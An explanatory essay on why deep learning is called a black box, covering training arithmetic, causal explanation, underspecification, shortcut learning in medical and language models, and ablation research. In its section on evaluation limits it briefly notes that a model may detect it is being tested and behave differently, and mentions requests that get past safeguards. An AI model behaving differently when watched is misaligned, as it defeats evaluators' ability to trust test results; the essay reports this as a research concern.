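# Why deep learning can judge outcomes without explaining them

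## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

Deep learning builds software by fitting a very large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples. Engineers choose the network's general form, collect examples, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs are close to the ones they want. Today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers are all built this way. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished program recognises a face or translates a sentence.

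People often call a neural network a black box because anyone can observe its outputs but nobody understands how it reaches them, even though every part is open to inspection. A common criticism of deep learning starts from this lack of understanding. The fitting procedure uses a score that measures how good an output is, but the score contains no information about what produced the output or which design change would improve the next one.

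### One step of training

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one replaces any negative sum with zero). The result goes to units in the next layer. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing one input, so they vary with the input, while the weights stay the same once training is finished.

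To train a network, developers need a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), a philosophical study of training, gives the squared loss as a common choice. It is the square of the difference between output and target. Developers then search for weights that make the average loss over the examples small, usually by gradient descent. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats.

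A model with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the model be y = wx, with w starting at 1, and let the one training example have the input 2 and the target 6. The model outputs 2, misses by 4, and has a squared loss of 16. The gradient with respect to w is

2 × (wx − target) × x = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16.

The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. The developer has picked a step size of 0.1, so the new weight is

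w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

The model now outputs 5.2, and the loss has dropped to 0.64. Further steps move w towards 3, where the loss on this example is zero. Training a real network adjusts all of its weights this way at once, over many batches of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this practical by computing every gradient in one backward pass through the layers.

The input 2 may be paired with 6 because the target is three times the input, because it is the input plus four, or because someone typed the 6 by mistake. The step is the same in every case, because the calculation doesn't use the reason for the pairing. The reason starts to matter when a new input arrives. With w at 3, the model outputs 30 for an input of 10, which is correct if the rule is tripling and 16 too high if the rule is adding four. More examples would expose the wrong rule here, and large datasets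 do expose many wrong rules, but only when they include an example for which the candidate rules give different answers.

An outcome judgement rates how good an output is without explaining what caused it. The loss is the clearest example, and test scores, rewards and human ratings are others.

### Every number in view

None of this procedure is hidden. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning class often have to implement backpropagation themselves. Anyone who has the finished network's file can also print the weights and follow an input through every multiplication. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense but calls their logic largely "semantically unintelligible".

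The one-weight model shows why this is not a contradiction. If x is hours worked and y is pay, then w = 3 is the hourly rate, and anyone who knows w knows what the model has learned. In a large network, no single weight has such a clear meaning. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that many networks learn to represent abstract properties of their surroundings, but that these representations do not line up neatly with individual parameter values. A person could check every multiplication between a photograph of a skin lesion and the output "malignant" and still not know whether the lesion's outline, its colour or the lighting made the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

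People also call a model a black box when a company refuses to publish it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts two earlier attempts to distinguish this secrecy from other kinds of opacity. Jenna Burrell (2016) traced opacity to scale, to the public's lack of technical training, and to secrecy by firms and states. Cynthia Rudin (2019) separated models too complicated for anyone to follow from models that are merely proprietary. Judging by its documentation, a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend is a black box only in the proprietary sense, so publishing it would resolve the complaint. But many large networks remain hard to understand even though anyone can now download their weights. The criticism of deep learning concerns the ignorance that remains after full disclosure, which Stein and Raidl trace in part to the complexity of training.

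### What an explanation would have to supply

Saying that a network lacks an explanation means little without some idea of what an explanation is. The most useful account here is the philosopher James Woodward's, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, C causes E if some intervention on C would change E or its probability. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book gives the example of a piano, where striking a key harder makes the note louder, so the striking is a cause of the sound. An explanation then has to show how the outcome would have changed under other conditions, not only that the outcome was to be expected. Woodward (1997) called this answering "what if things had been different" questions.

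A rule can predict outcomes perfectly without explaining them. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells an old example in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The rule "men who take the pill do not become pregnant" correctly predicts his case and every similar one, but it explains none of them, because the men would not become pregnant without the pills either.

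Woodward requires an intervention to fix the factor in question entirely and to affect the outcome only through that factor. Giving patients a drug fails the second requirement if being handed a pill raises their hopes and the hope helps them recover. They could then recover even if the drug itself had no effect. The intervention must also not result from anything that affects the outcome by another route, and it must leave the other causes of the outcome unchanged.

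The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a related distinction between association (seeing) and intervention (doing). His note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of a shop whose sales records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The records cannot show what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because customers would react to the change. Pearl puts "why" questions on a third, higher level, because answering them requires knowing what would have happened if a past event had gone differently.

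The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example that applies directly to neural networks. Air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. Someone who sees the needle drop has good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger gives them no such reason. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(needle low)) equals P(storm), where "do" means that someone has set the value.

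A neural network can learn to forecast storms from barometer readings even though the readings don't cause storms. The readings do cause the network's forecasts, since changing a reading changes the forecast. An accurate forecast doesn't show what causes storms or how the program produces its forecasts, and calling the network a black box is a remark about the program. Unlike doctors and economists, researchers studying the program can set any input to an exact value, or any activation if they have access to the internals, and run the same case again.

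Woodward's theory defines causes in terms of interventions, which are themselves a kind of cause. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this circularity is hard to avoid if the theory is about what causal claims mean, but harmless if it is about how to test them. The circularity is a minor problem for neural networks, where testing is mostly what matters.

### Three questions behind one "why"

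People who ask why a network did something may want any of three things. *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working*, a 2022 MIT News explainer, describes a case in which the three differ. A model meant to help doctors labels a skin lesion as cancerous correctly, but it relies on an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue.

One question is why the model gave this output for this input. The answer is the mark, and researchers can confirm it by removing the mark from the picture, leaving the lesion alone, and checking whether the label changes. Another question is why training made the model tend to rely on such marks. That answer lies in the photographs it learned from and in how gradient descent adjusted the model to fit them. A third question, which facts about marks and lesions don't answer, is why adjusting millions of numbers to fit old photographs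 should produce correct labels for new ones.

Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Stein and Raidl separate "prediction opacity", not knowing which real-world patterns the finished function encodes, from "learning opacity", not understanding how the weights evolve during training. Learning opacity covers much of both the question about tendencies and the question about the method. Stein and Raidl also observe that designers with complete access to the training process may still not understand it, so the point about disclosure applies to training as well as to the trained model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports that Florian Boge (2022) similarly distinguishes how a network learns from what it learns.

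It matters which question is being asked, because progress on one may not help answer the others. A doctor who learns about the mark still doesn't know why large networks perform well on new cases, and a mathematician with a complete theory of why they do might still be unable to say what determined the verdict on one patient's photograph.

### The criticism in two parts

Critics of deep learning claim that it doesn't explain what causes a model's outputs and therefore offers no systematic way to improve the model.

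Training produces causal information by Woodward's standard, so the claim about causes is false if taken literally. A gradient measures how the loss would change if one weight were slightly larger, and training computes this for every weight at every step. But this information covers only the effect of single weights on the loss, and single weights mean nothing to a human reader. It is also accurate only for small changes. In the worked example, multiplying the gradient of −16 by the change in w of 1.6 gives a predicted fall in the loss of 25.6, but the loss was only 16 and actually fell by 15.36. Woodward calls the range of changes over which a relationship keeps holding its invariance, and here that range is very narrow. Training does not provide an account that uses factors a person can recognise, such as the mark in the photograph, and that holds over changes large enough to be of interest.

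The claim about improvement also needs care. Gradient descent is a very systematic way to lower the loss, but it doesn't help people choose which examples to collect, how many layers to use, which loss to lower or how large a step to take. In the example, a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.1 would have moved the weight to 5.8 and raised the loss from 16 to 31.36. Stein and Raidl write that when a trained network does badly on its test, researchers adjust such settings and train again.

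Barez and colleagues put both claims in practical terms, in an argument they credit largely to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. If a tester finds a request that gets past a safeguard, the test shows that the safeguard failed, but not why it failed, which components were responsible or how to improve the system. The tester can still learn something about the cause from outside the model, by rewording the request piece by piece to find which words the failure depends on. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the finding holds no clues about the cause. But rewording locates the cause only in the request. Identifying the part of the model that responded to those words requires looking inside it, with methods that have become a research field of their own.

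Even when researchers can inspect the inside of a neural network, they may not know where to look for an explanation. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that this sets deep learning apart from other fields with unfinished theories. Researchers in medicine and neuroscience also have only partial accounts of the mechanisms they study, but nobody calls those fields alchemy, as people have called deep learning. Nguyen argues that researchers in mature sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the subatomic particle, and settle it there. With a network, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the course of optimisation, the training data or several of these together. He adds that several explanations, many of them devised after the fact,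 may fit the same behaviour equally well.

Nguyen also explains how deep learning can advance so fast without a mature theory. He distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (scientific understanding) and operational rigour (reliable performance). In aeronautics, performance tests check that a machine behaves as a well-understood theory requires. In deep learning, he argues, testing replaces the theory. Researchers optimise systems for the same measures they use to assess them, so scores can keep improving even without such a theory. Medicine has no such feedback loop, for practical and ethical reasons.

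This supports the claim about causes and, at least in part, counts against the claim about improvement. Developers clearly can make systems better at whatever the measures capture. Nguyen also raises the possibility that some networks have no description short enough for a person to grasp, in which case critics might not be able to get the kind of explanation they want. In individual cases, too, one claim can be true without the other. A developer may retrain a model until a fault disappears and never learn what caused it, or may find the cause and have no way to remove it without breaking something else.

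## Why does a good test score not show how a model reaches its answers?

Developers usually judge a finished network on held-out data, examples they kept back from training. A model that has only memorised its training set will score poorly on these. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the score as, in effect, a guarantee about average performance on further data from the same source. For some purposes that is enough. But held-out examples normally share the quirks of the training examples, because both come from one collection. If two rules give the right answers throughout that collection, a model can score equally well using either.

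### Two features that always agree

A model might recognise cows in photographs by computing y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The input x₁ is 1 if the picture contains a cow-shaped animal and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if there is grass in the background and 0 otherwise. The target is 1 for a cow and 0 for anything else. In the training photographs, every cow has grass in the background and no other animal does, so the two inputs are always equal.

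With weights of (1, 0), the output depends only on the animal. With (0, 1) it depends only on the grass, and with (0.5, 0.5) it depends equally on both. Each of these pairs gives 1 for every cow and 0 for everything else, so each has zero loss, as does any other pair that adds up to 1. All of these models also score perfectly on held-out photographs from the same collection. But for a photograph of a cow on a beach, which is the input (1, 0), the model that relies on the animal gives 1, the one that relies on the grass gives 0, and the one that relies on both gives 0.5.

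The starting weights determine which of these pairs gradient descent reaches. The gradient is 2 × (y − target) × x₁ for w₁ and 2 × (y − target) × x₂ for w₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal, the gradients are too, and every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings the sum of the weights to 1 but never changes the difference between them. From a start at (0, 0) it ends at (0.5, 0.5), from (0.9, −0.1) at (1, 0), and from (−0.1, 0.9) at (0, 1). Developers normally pick the starting weights at random, so whether the model relies on the cow or the grass depends on chance.

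Adding one photograph of a cow on a beach, with the target 1, would leave (1, 0) as the only pair with zero loss. Noticing that such a photograph is missing is harder than adding it. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, with cows in meadows and camels in deserts. Someone who discovers that the model is sorting meadows from deserts, instead of cows from camels, knows both why it failed and which pictures to collect.

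### Fifty copies of one model

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. To find out how common this is, they ran procedures like those companies use in products several times each, usually changing only the random seed (the number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights). After confirming that the resulting models scored nearly the same on held-out data, they gave the models stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour.

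One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier, trained on far more pictures, showed the same pattern. But when the researchers only made the images brighter, the ResNet-50 copies differed by just 0.3 points, so training had constrained some kinds of behaviour much more than others.

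The medical results are similar but less striking. The performance of ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. With photographs of skin conditions, sampling noise could explain the variation for all but one of the skin types the researchers checked, and they describe that analysis as exploratory.

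The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences that mentioned one person by profession and also someone else, with wording that made clear which of them the pronoun meant. The researchers measured how much each model's answers shifted with the pronoun's gender, and correlated this shift with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in how closely they followed occupational stereotypes.

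Models other than neural networks also have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a standard model of epidemics with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early cases equally well, but at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and under 5% in the second. A better fit to the early case numbers would not help epidemiologists choose between them, but other evidence can, such as clinical studies of how long patients stay infectious.

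Underspecification differs from a conflict between a model's score and its purpose. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with a study of skin lesions in which doctors had drawn in ink around the ones they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so a model has to use the ink to get the best possible score. Every well-trained copy should then have the same fault. If copies with equal scores have different faults, there may be a sounder model that is just as accurate, and the developers need a criterion besides the score to find it.

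### Inference by matching words

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the test data for a reason that fails elsewhere, like the grass behind the cows. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for one in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of "The actor paid the judge" appears in the other sentence. The word check gives the wrong answer when the starting sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains all the same words but means that the judge paid the actor.

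Training on the usual data set for this task did little to steer models away from the word check. The researchers found 2,158 examples in which the check gave the right answer and 261 in which it gave the wrong one. So they generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, called HANS, to test this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs.

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work, it was right at least 95% of the time. On the pairs where they fail, it was right 16%, 4% and 16% of the time for the three versions of the shortcut. Guessing would have scored 50%, so these low scores are what we would expect from a model that applied the wrong rule fairly consistently, rather than one that was guessing. Difficult sentences don't explain the pattern, since untrained people recruited online averaged 76% and did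 about equally well on both halves.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with another 30,000 sentence pairs built in the same way as HANS, and its accuracy rose to 100% on every part of the test. But the model might only have learned the sentence patterns. When the researchers left some patterns out of the extra training, BERT did well on some of them and failed completely on others. In one case, the extra training included passive sentences only in pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first. BERT then got every passive pair wrong when the second sentence did follow, so it had probably learned a new shortcut in place of the old one.

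These results came from a single BERT model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 BERT models on the same data, varying only the random elements of training. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

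Later researchers examined the same 100 models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful ones used the grammar of the sentence, while the others used something close to a word count that ignores order. Juneja and colleagues (2022), cited in the same paper, found that the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. As in the cow example, training could stop in more than one place with a good score.

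### X-rays and the marks on them

In 2020 many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models and assembled their data the way earlier groups had. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated the COVID-19 patients from the others perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that the result was a system that could learn to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

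The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray from a patient with the disease above a random X-ray from a patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. When the models were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original collection, the AUC fell similarly, from 0.995 to 0.70. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer because its positive and negative images came from one region.

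A drop like this doesn't identify the shortcut, and it could have another cause. For instance, patients whose X-rays appear in publications may have more visible disease. But the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and when they used simpler models. Maps of the most influential parts of each image sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

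An earlier study of pneumonia shows that knowing only which hospital system an X-ray came from can be enough for a high score. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of the disease. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the new images from the first two systems only by their system's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

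Testing at a new hospital is therefore sensible, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it isn't enough, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. Their networks could learn to infer a patient's sex from an X-ray and still do so at other hospitals. If more men than women had the disease at both the original and new hospitals, a model could use sex as a clue and still pass the outside test. The X-ray detectors probably did little harm, because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests, and DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was rare or nonexistent.

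### Shortcuts in newer models

The models in these studies are old, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence of what today's systems get wrong. Newer medical research has mixed results. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes an audit of X-ray collections using networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. The popular public collection COVIDx contained shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections assembled by medical professionals contained neither.

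Some medical networks perform nearly as well at new hospitals, without the large drop seen in the COVID-19 study. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers six studies published since 2022. In one, the AUC of a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. In another, the AUC of a prostate cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Six studies are a small sample, though, and part of a model's score at a new hospital might come from a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

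Newer and larger models have this problem too. Schirris and colleagues cite evidence that foundation models for pathology, which learn from large collections of tissue images and serve as the basis for many other tools, memorise which medical centre an image came from. More data doesn't necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), though less biased and more accurately labelled data can. In the cow example, adding a million more photographs of cows in meadows would not narrow the choice of weights.

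Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, still count shortcuts among the main limits of behavioural evaluation, which tests a model by its outputs alone. They add several others for language models. One is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Developers struggle to prevent this because modern language models learn from so much of the web, and even a single copy of a test can inflate the score. Another is saturation. Once most models get nearly everything right, a test no longer separates them or exposes their remaining faults, and models usually reach that point well before they have the broader ability the test was meant to measure. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

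Testers can deal with contamination by writing new questions, and with saturation by writing harder ones. Shortcuts are more difficult to remove, because new questions of the same kind will contain the same patterns. Barez and colleagues also point out that a score describes the model on the day of the test. If the developer keeps training it after release, the mechanism behind an answer can change while the measured behaviour stays the same.

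### Changing the input on purpose

Tests can reveal a shortcut without anyone looking inside the model. McCoy and colleagues discovered the word-matching shortcut by writing sentences for which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. Barez and colleagues cite this study to support their conclusion that, without looking inside a model, nobody can tell a sound mechanism from a shortcut until the model fails in use. The study is a counterexample, so that conclusion is too strong.

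Changing an input deliberately is an intervention. In the cow example, two chosen inputs reveal both weights, because the model outputs w₁ for (1, 0) and w₂ for (0, 1). Ordinary photographs would not determine these weights, however many were used. D'Amour and colleagues recommend a version of this test for real networks, which they call contrastive evaluation. The tester changes one thing about an input and compares the two outputs. This comparison makes it easy to see a dependence that an average over thousands of unrelated examples can hide.

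DeGrave and colleagues used this method to check what their maps had suggested. They took one X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped the side markers. The swap raised the model's probability of COVID-19 for the healthy patient's X-ray from roughly one in a million to about 50%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. The marker was therefore a cause of the output in Woodward's sense. It wasn't the only one, because the sick patient's X-ray still received a probability of about 99% after the swap.

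Outside tests can also show that a plausible explanation is incomplete. Schirris and colleagues examined a model that uses tissue images to estimate the risk from colorectal cancer. Earlier analyses suggested that it gave lower risk scores where immune cells had moved into a tumour in an organised way, which makes medical sense. But when the researchers shifted the model's field of view slightly to include more immune cells, the score rose in the case they show. Other areas with such cells did get low scores, so the explanation was incomplete rather than false. The experiment was less controlled than the marker swap, because shifting the view adds some tissue and removes other tissue.

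Two explanations of a model can predict its outputs equally well, so their accuracy doesn't always show which one better describes how the model works. Schirris and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, predict the cancer model's scores for 132 pieces of tissue from a written explanation. GPT-4o achieved an AUC of 0.62 with both a detailed explanation and a crude one (tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it). To decide between them, someone would have to find tissue for which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

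Outside tests can therefore show which properties of an input matter, and roughly how much, if someone thinks of the property and can change it without changing much else. McCoy and colleagues started with three specific guesses about shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues got the idea of testing the side markers from maps they computed with the network's gradients, so even their outside test relied on access to the model.

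Guessing gets harder when properties interact. Testing 30 yes-or-no properties one at a time takes 30 comparisons, but the properties can occur in more than a billion combinations. If a model goes wrong only when four particular properties occur together, testers could try each one separately and find nothing. For the same reason, as Barez and colleagues note, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has some ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Even after a thousand failures, the model might still succeed on a request nobody has tried.

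No amount of testing outputs can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output for every possible input. One program might triple a number by multiplying it by three, and another by adding three copies of it together. The difference doesn't matter to people who only want the answer, but it matters to a developer who wants to alter one step, because the effect of the change depends on how the program works.

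## How do developers improve models without knowing why they work?

Developers usually can't predict what a change to a network will do, so they make the change and measure the result. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by the groups SII and Xinxu AI on training a large language model, divides this routine into four steps: proposing a change, training a model with it, measuring how good the model is, and updating the design. Developers keep the change if the score improved and discard it if not. The next proposal starts from the updated design.

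In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) applied this loop to one part of the Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Some layers in the standard design multiply their input by a table of weights, replace negative results with zero, and multiply by a second table. Shazeer, who worked at Google, added a gate. The gated layer computes two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them pair by pair, so that one set can strengthen or weaken the other.

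The gate adds a third table of weights, and a model with more weights might do better for that reason alone. Shazeer therefore cut the width of the gated layers from 3,072 units to 2,048. Each layer takes in 768 numbers, so it has 4,718,592 weights in both versions (2 × 768 × 3,072 without the gate and 3 × 768 × 2,048 with it).

He then compared the losses on held-out text. To see how much chance affects the result, he trained four copies of each design for an eighth of the full length. The standard layer scored 1.997 and a gated version called SwiGLU scored 1.944, while the standard deviation between copies of one design was 0.01 or less. After full training SwiGLU was still ahead, at 1.636 against 1.677. Full training reversed the result for another candidate, GELU, which has no gate. GELU beat the standard layer by 0.014 in the short runs, nearly three times the variation between copies,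 but was slightly behind after the full run.

Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers worked, and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many variants of the Transformer. Gated versions again had a lower final loss than the plain one, although some of them did worse on a question-answering test. Gated layers are now common in openly published language models.

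Six years after Shazeer's remark, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They argue that gates speed up gradient descent by making it correct different kinds of error at more even rates. The condition number κ measures the unevenness as the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest. In their setting, each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the loss. Cutting the loss to a hundredth can therefore take about 460 steps if κ is 100, but no more than 44 if κ is 10.

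Lyu and colleagues prove that gating lowers κ in very wide two-layer networks with random inputs. In their experiments with larger networks, gated networks fitted the training data faster than networks without gates, but the gap between training loss and held-out loss was about the same, which is consistent with this account. Chatbots have far more than two layers, so the proof makes this cause plausible for them but does not establish it.

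### What an ablation shows

In an ablation, developers remove one component from a design, leave the rest unchanged, retrain the model and compare the scores. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so if the score drops by more than chance can account for, the component was a cause of the higher score. Developers therefore gain causal knowledge about large changes that people can name, which the gradient does not provide. But ablations don't reveal how the component has its effect, just as removing a fuse shows that a radio needs it but not what it does.

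The result also depends on what the developer held fixed. Nguyen notes that comparisons between methods are sensitive to settings such as the step size, and that researchers often have to revise their conclusions about which method is best when they change the experimental conditions.

Batch normalisation, one of the most widely used techniques of the 2010s, is a good example. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it as an extra operation inside the network. Training processes examples in small batches. For each activation, the operation subtracts the mean of its values across the batch and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do 20, 40, 60 and 80. The network then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so training can undo the operation wherever it does harm.

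The image classifier that Ioffe and Szegedy started from needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. With batch normalisation alone, it needed 13.3 million. Their best-known figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from a version that needed 2.1 million but also had a step size five times larger and six other changes. Without normalisation, the larger step size made the original network's weights grow until the computer could no longer represent them.

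Adding batch normalisation to the original classifier saves a little over half of the training steps, but removing it from the fast version would probably make training fail. Its contribution depends on the rest of the design, so a developer who tests changes one at a time could reject the larger step size as harmful and never find that it works with batch normalisation.

### The wrong reason for a real gain

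Each update to a network's early layers changes the inputs to its later layers, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this problem internal covariate shift, and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by keeping those inputs steady. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, they found that activations stayed steadier during training with normalisation than without it. But normalisation also alters other things, so this comparison can't show whether the steadiness is what speeds up training.

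In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to later layers steady. They trained an image classifier without batch normalisation, with it, and with random noise added straight after it. The noise shifted and stretched the activations by amounts that changed at every step, so the later layers never received steady inputs. The noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one, even though its activations were less steady than the plain network's.

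Steady inputs therefore can't be what makes batch normalisation work. Unsteady inputs may still be harmful, because the same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift, measuring how much each layer's gradient changes when earlier layers are updated. By this measure, normalised networks often had as much shift as plain ones, or more.

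Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different cause. A gradient is normally accurate only for small changes to the weights, but they found that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly, so the gradient stays accurate enough to guide longer steps. Early in training, the gradient varied nearly a hundred times less along the path of a step in the normalised network than in the plain one. This would explain why normalisation allows larger steps.

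Other ways of rescaling activations also smoothed the loss and sped up training, even though they left the inputs less steady than in a plain network. This is further evidence against the original explanation but weaker evidence for the new one, because it shows only that smoothness and speed occur together, whereas the noise experiment had changed steadiness on its own. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepted the case against internal covariate shift but raised another possibility, that normalisation helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately.

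By then most deep learning models included batch normalisation by default. Developers had benefited from it for three years even though the usual explanation for why it worked was probably wrong, and learning this gave them no reason to stop using it.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, a few months before the noise experiment, Ali Rahimi of Google told a leading machine-learning conference that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. An article in *Science*, quoted in MindBlog's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), summarised his complaint that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others fail, and that they have no rigorous criteria for choosing one network design over another. Rahimi recommended more ablation studies.

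Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that calling machine learning "alchemy" was insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only once these have practical importance.

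LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. He wrote that machine-learning researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would reach a good solution, although in practice it often did. They worked instead on methods that had better proofs but gave worse results. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

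This is a good argument against demanding proofs before using a method, but Rahimi wasn't demanding them. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." He agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up research. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would help researchers pass on what they had learned, because newcomers hear only about whole models and the work looks like magic to them. The noise experiment is the kind he was asking for, since it needed little mathematics and settled a question that was still open after three years of successful use.

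LeCun's examples also support Rahimi in one respect. Engineers improved steam engines for decades by trial and error, but this didn't show them how much better an engine could be. It took Sadi Carnot's theory to show that an engine's efficiency is limited by the temperatures it works between.

### Search as a method

Developers can improve a model systematically without any theory of why the changes work, by running a search that proposes changes, scores them and keeps the best. This is a more serious objection to the critics' claim about improvement than the one LeCun made.

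Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, defended a broader version of this view in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, had beaten methods that built in what researchers knew about chess, speech or vision. Sutton was writing about knowledge of the task, not knowledge of why a network behaves as it does. Nguyen connects the argument to explanation, saying that once developers can count on more data and computing power to improve results, they have less need to know why a model works. Scaling laws now let developers forecast those improvements.

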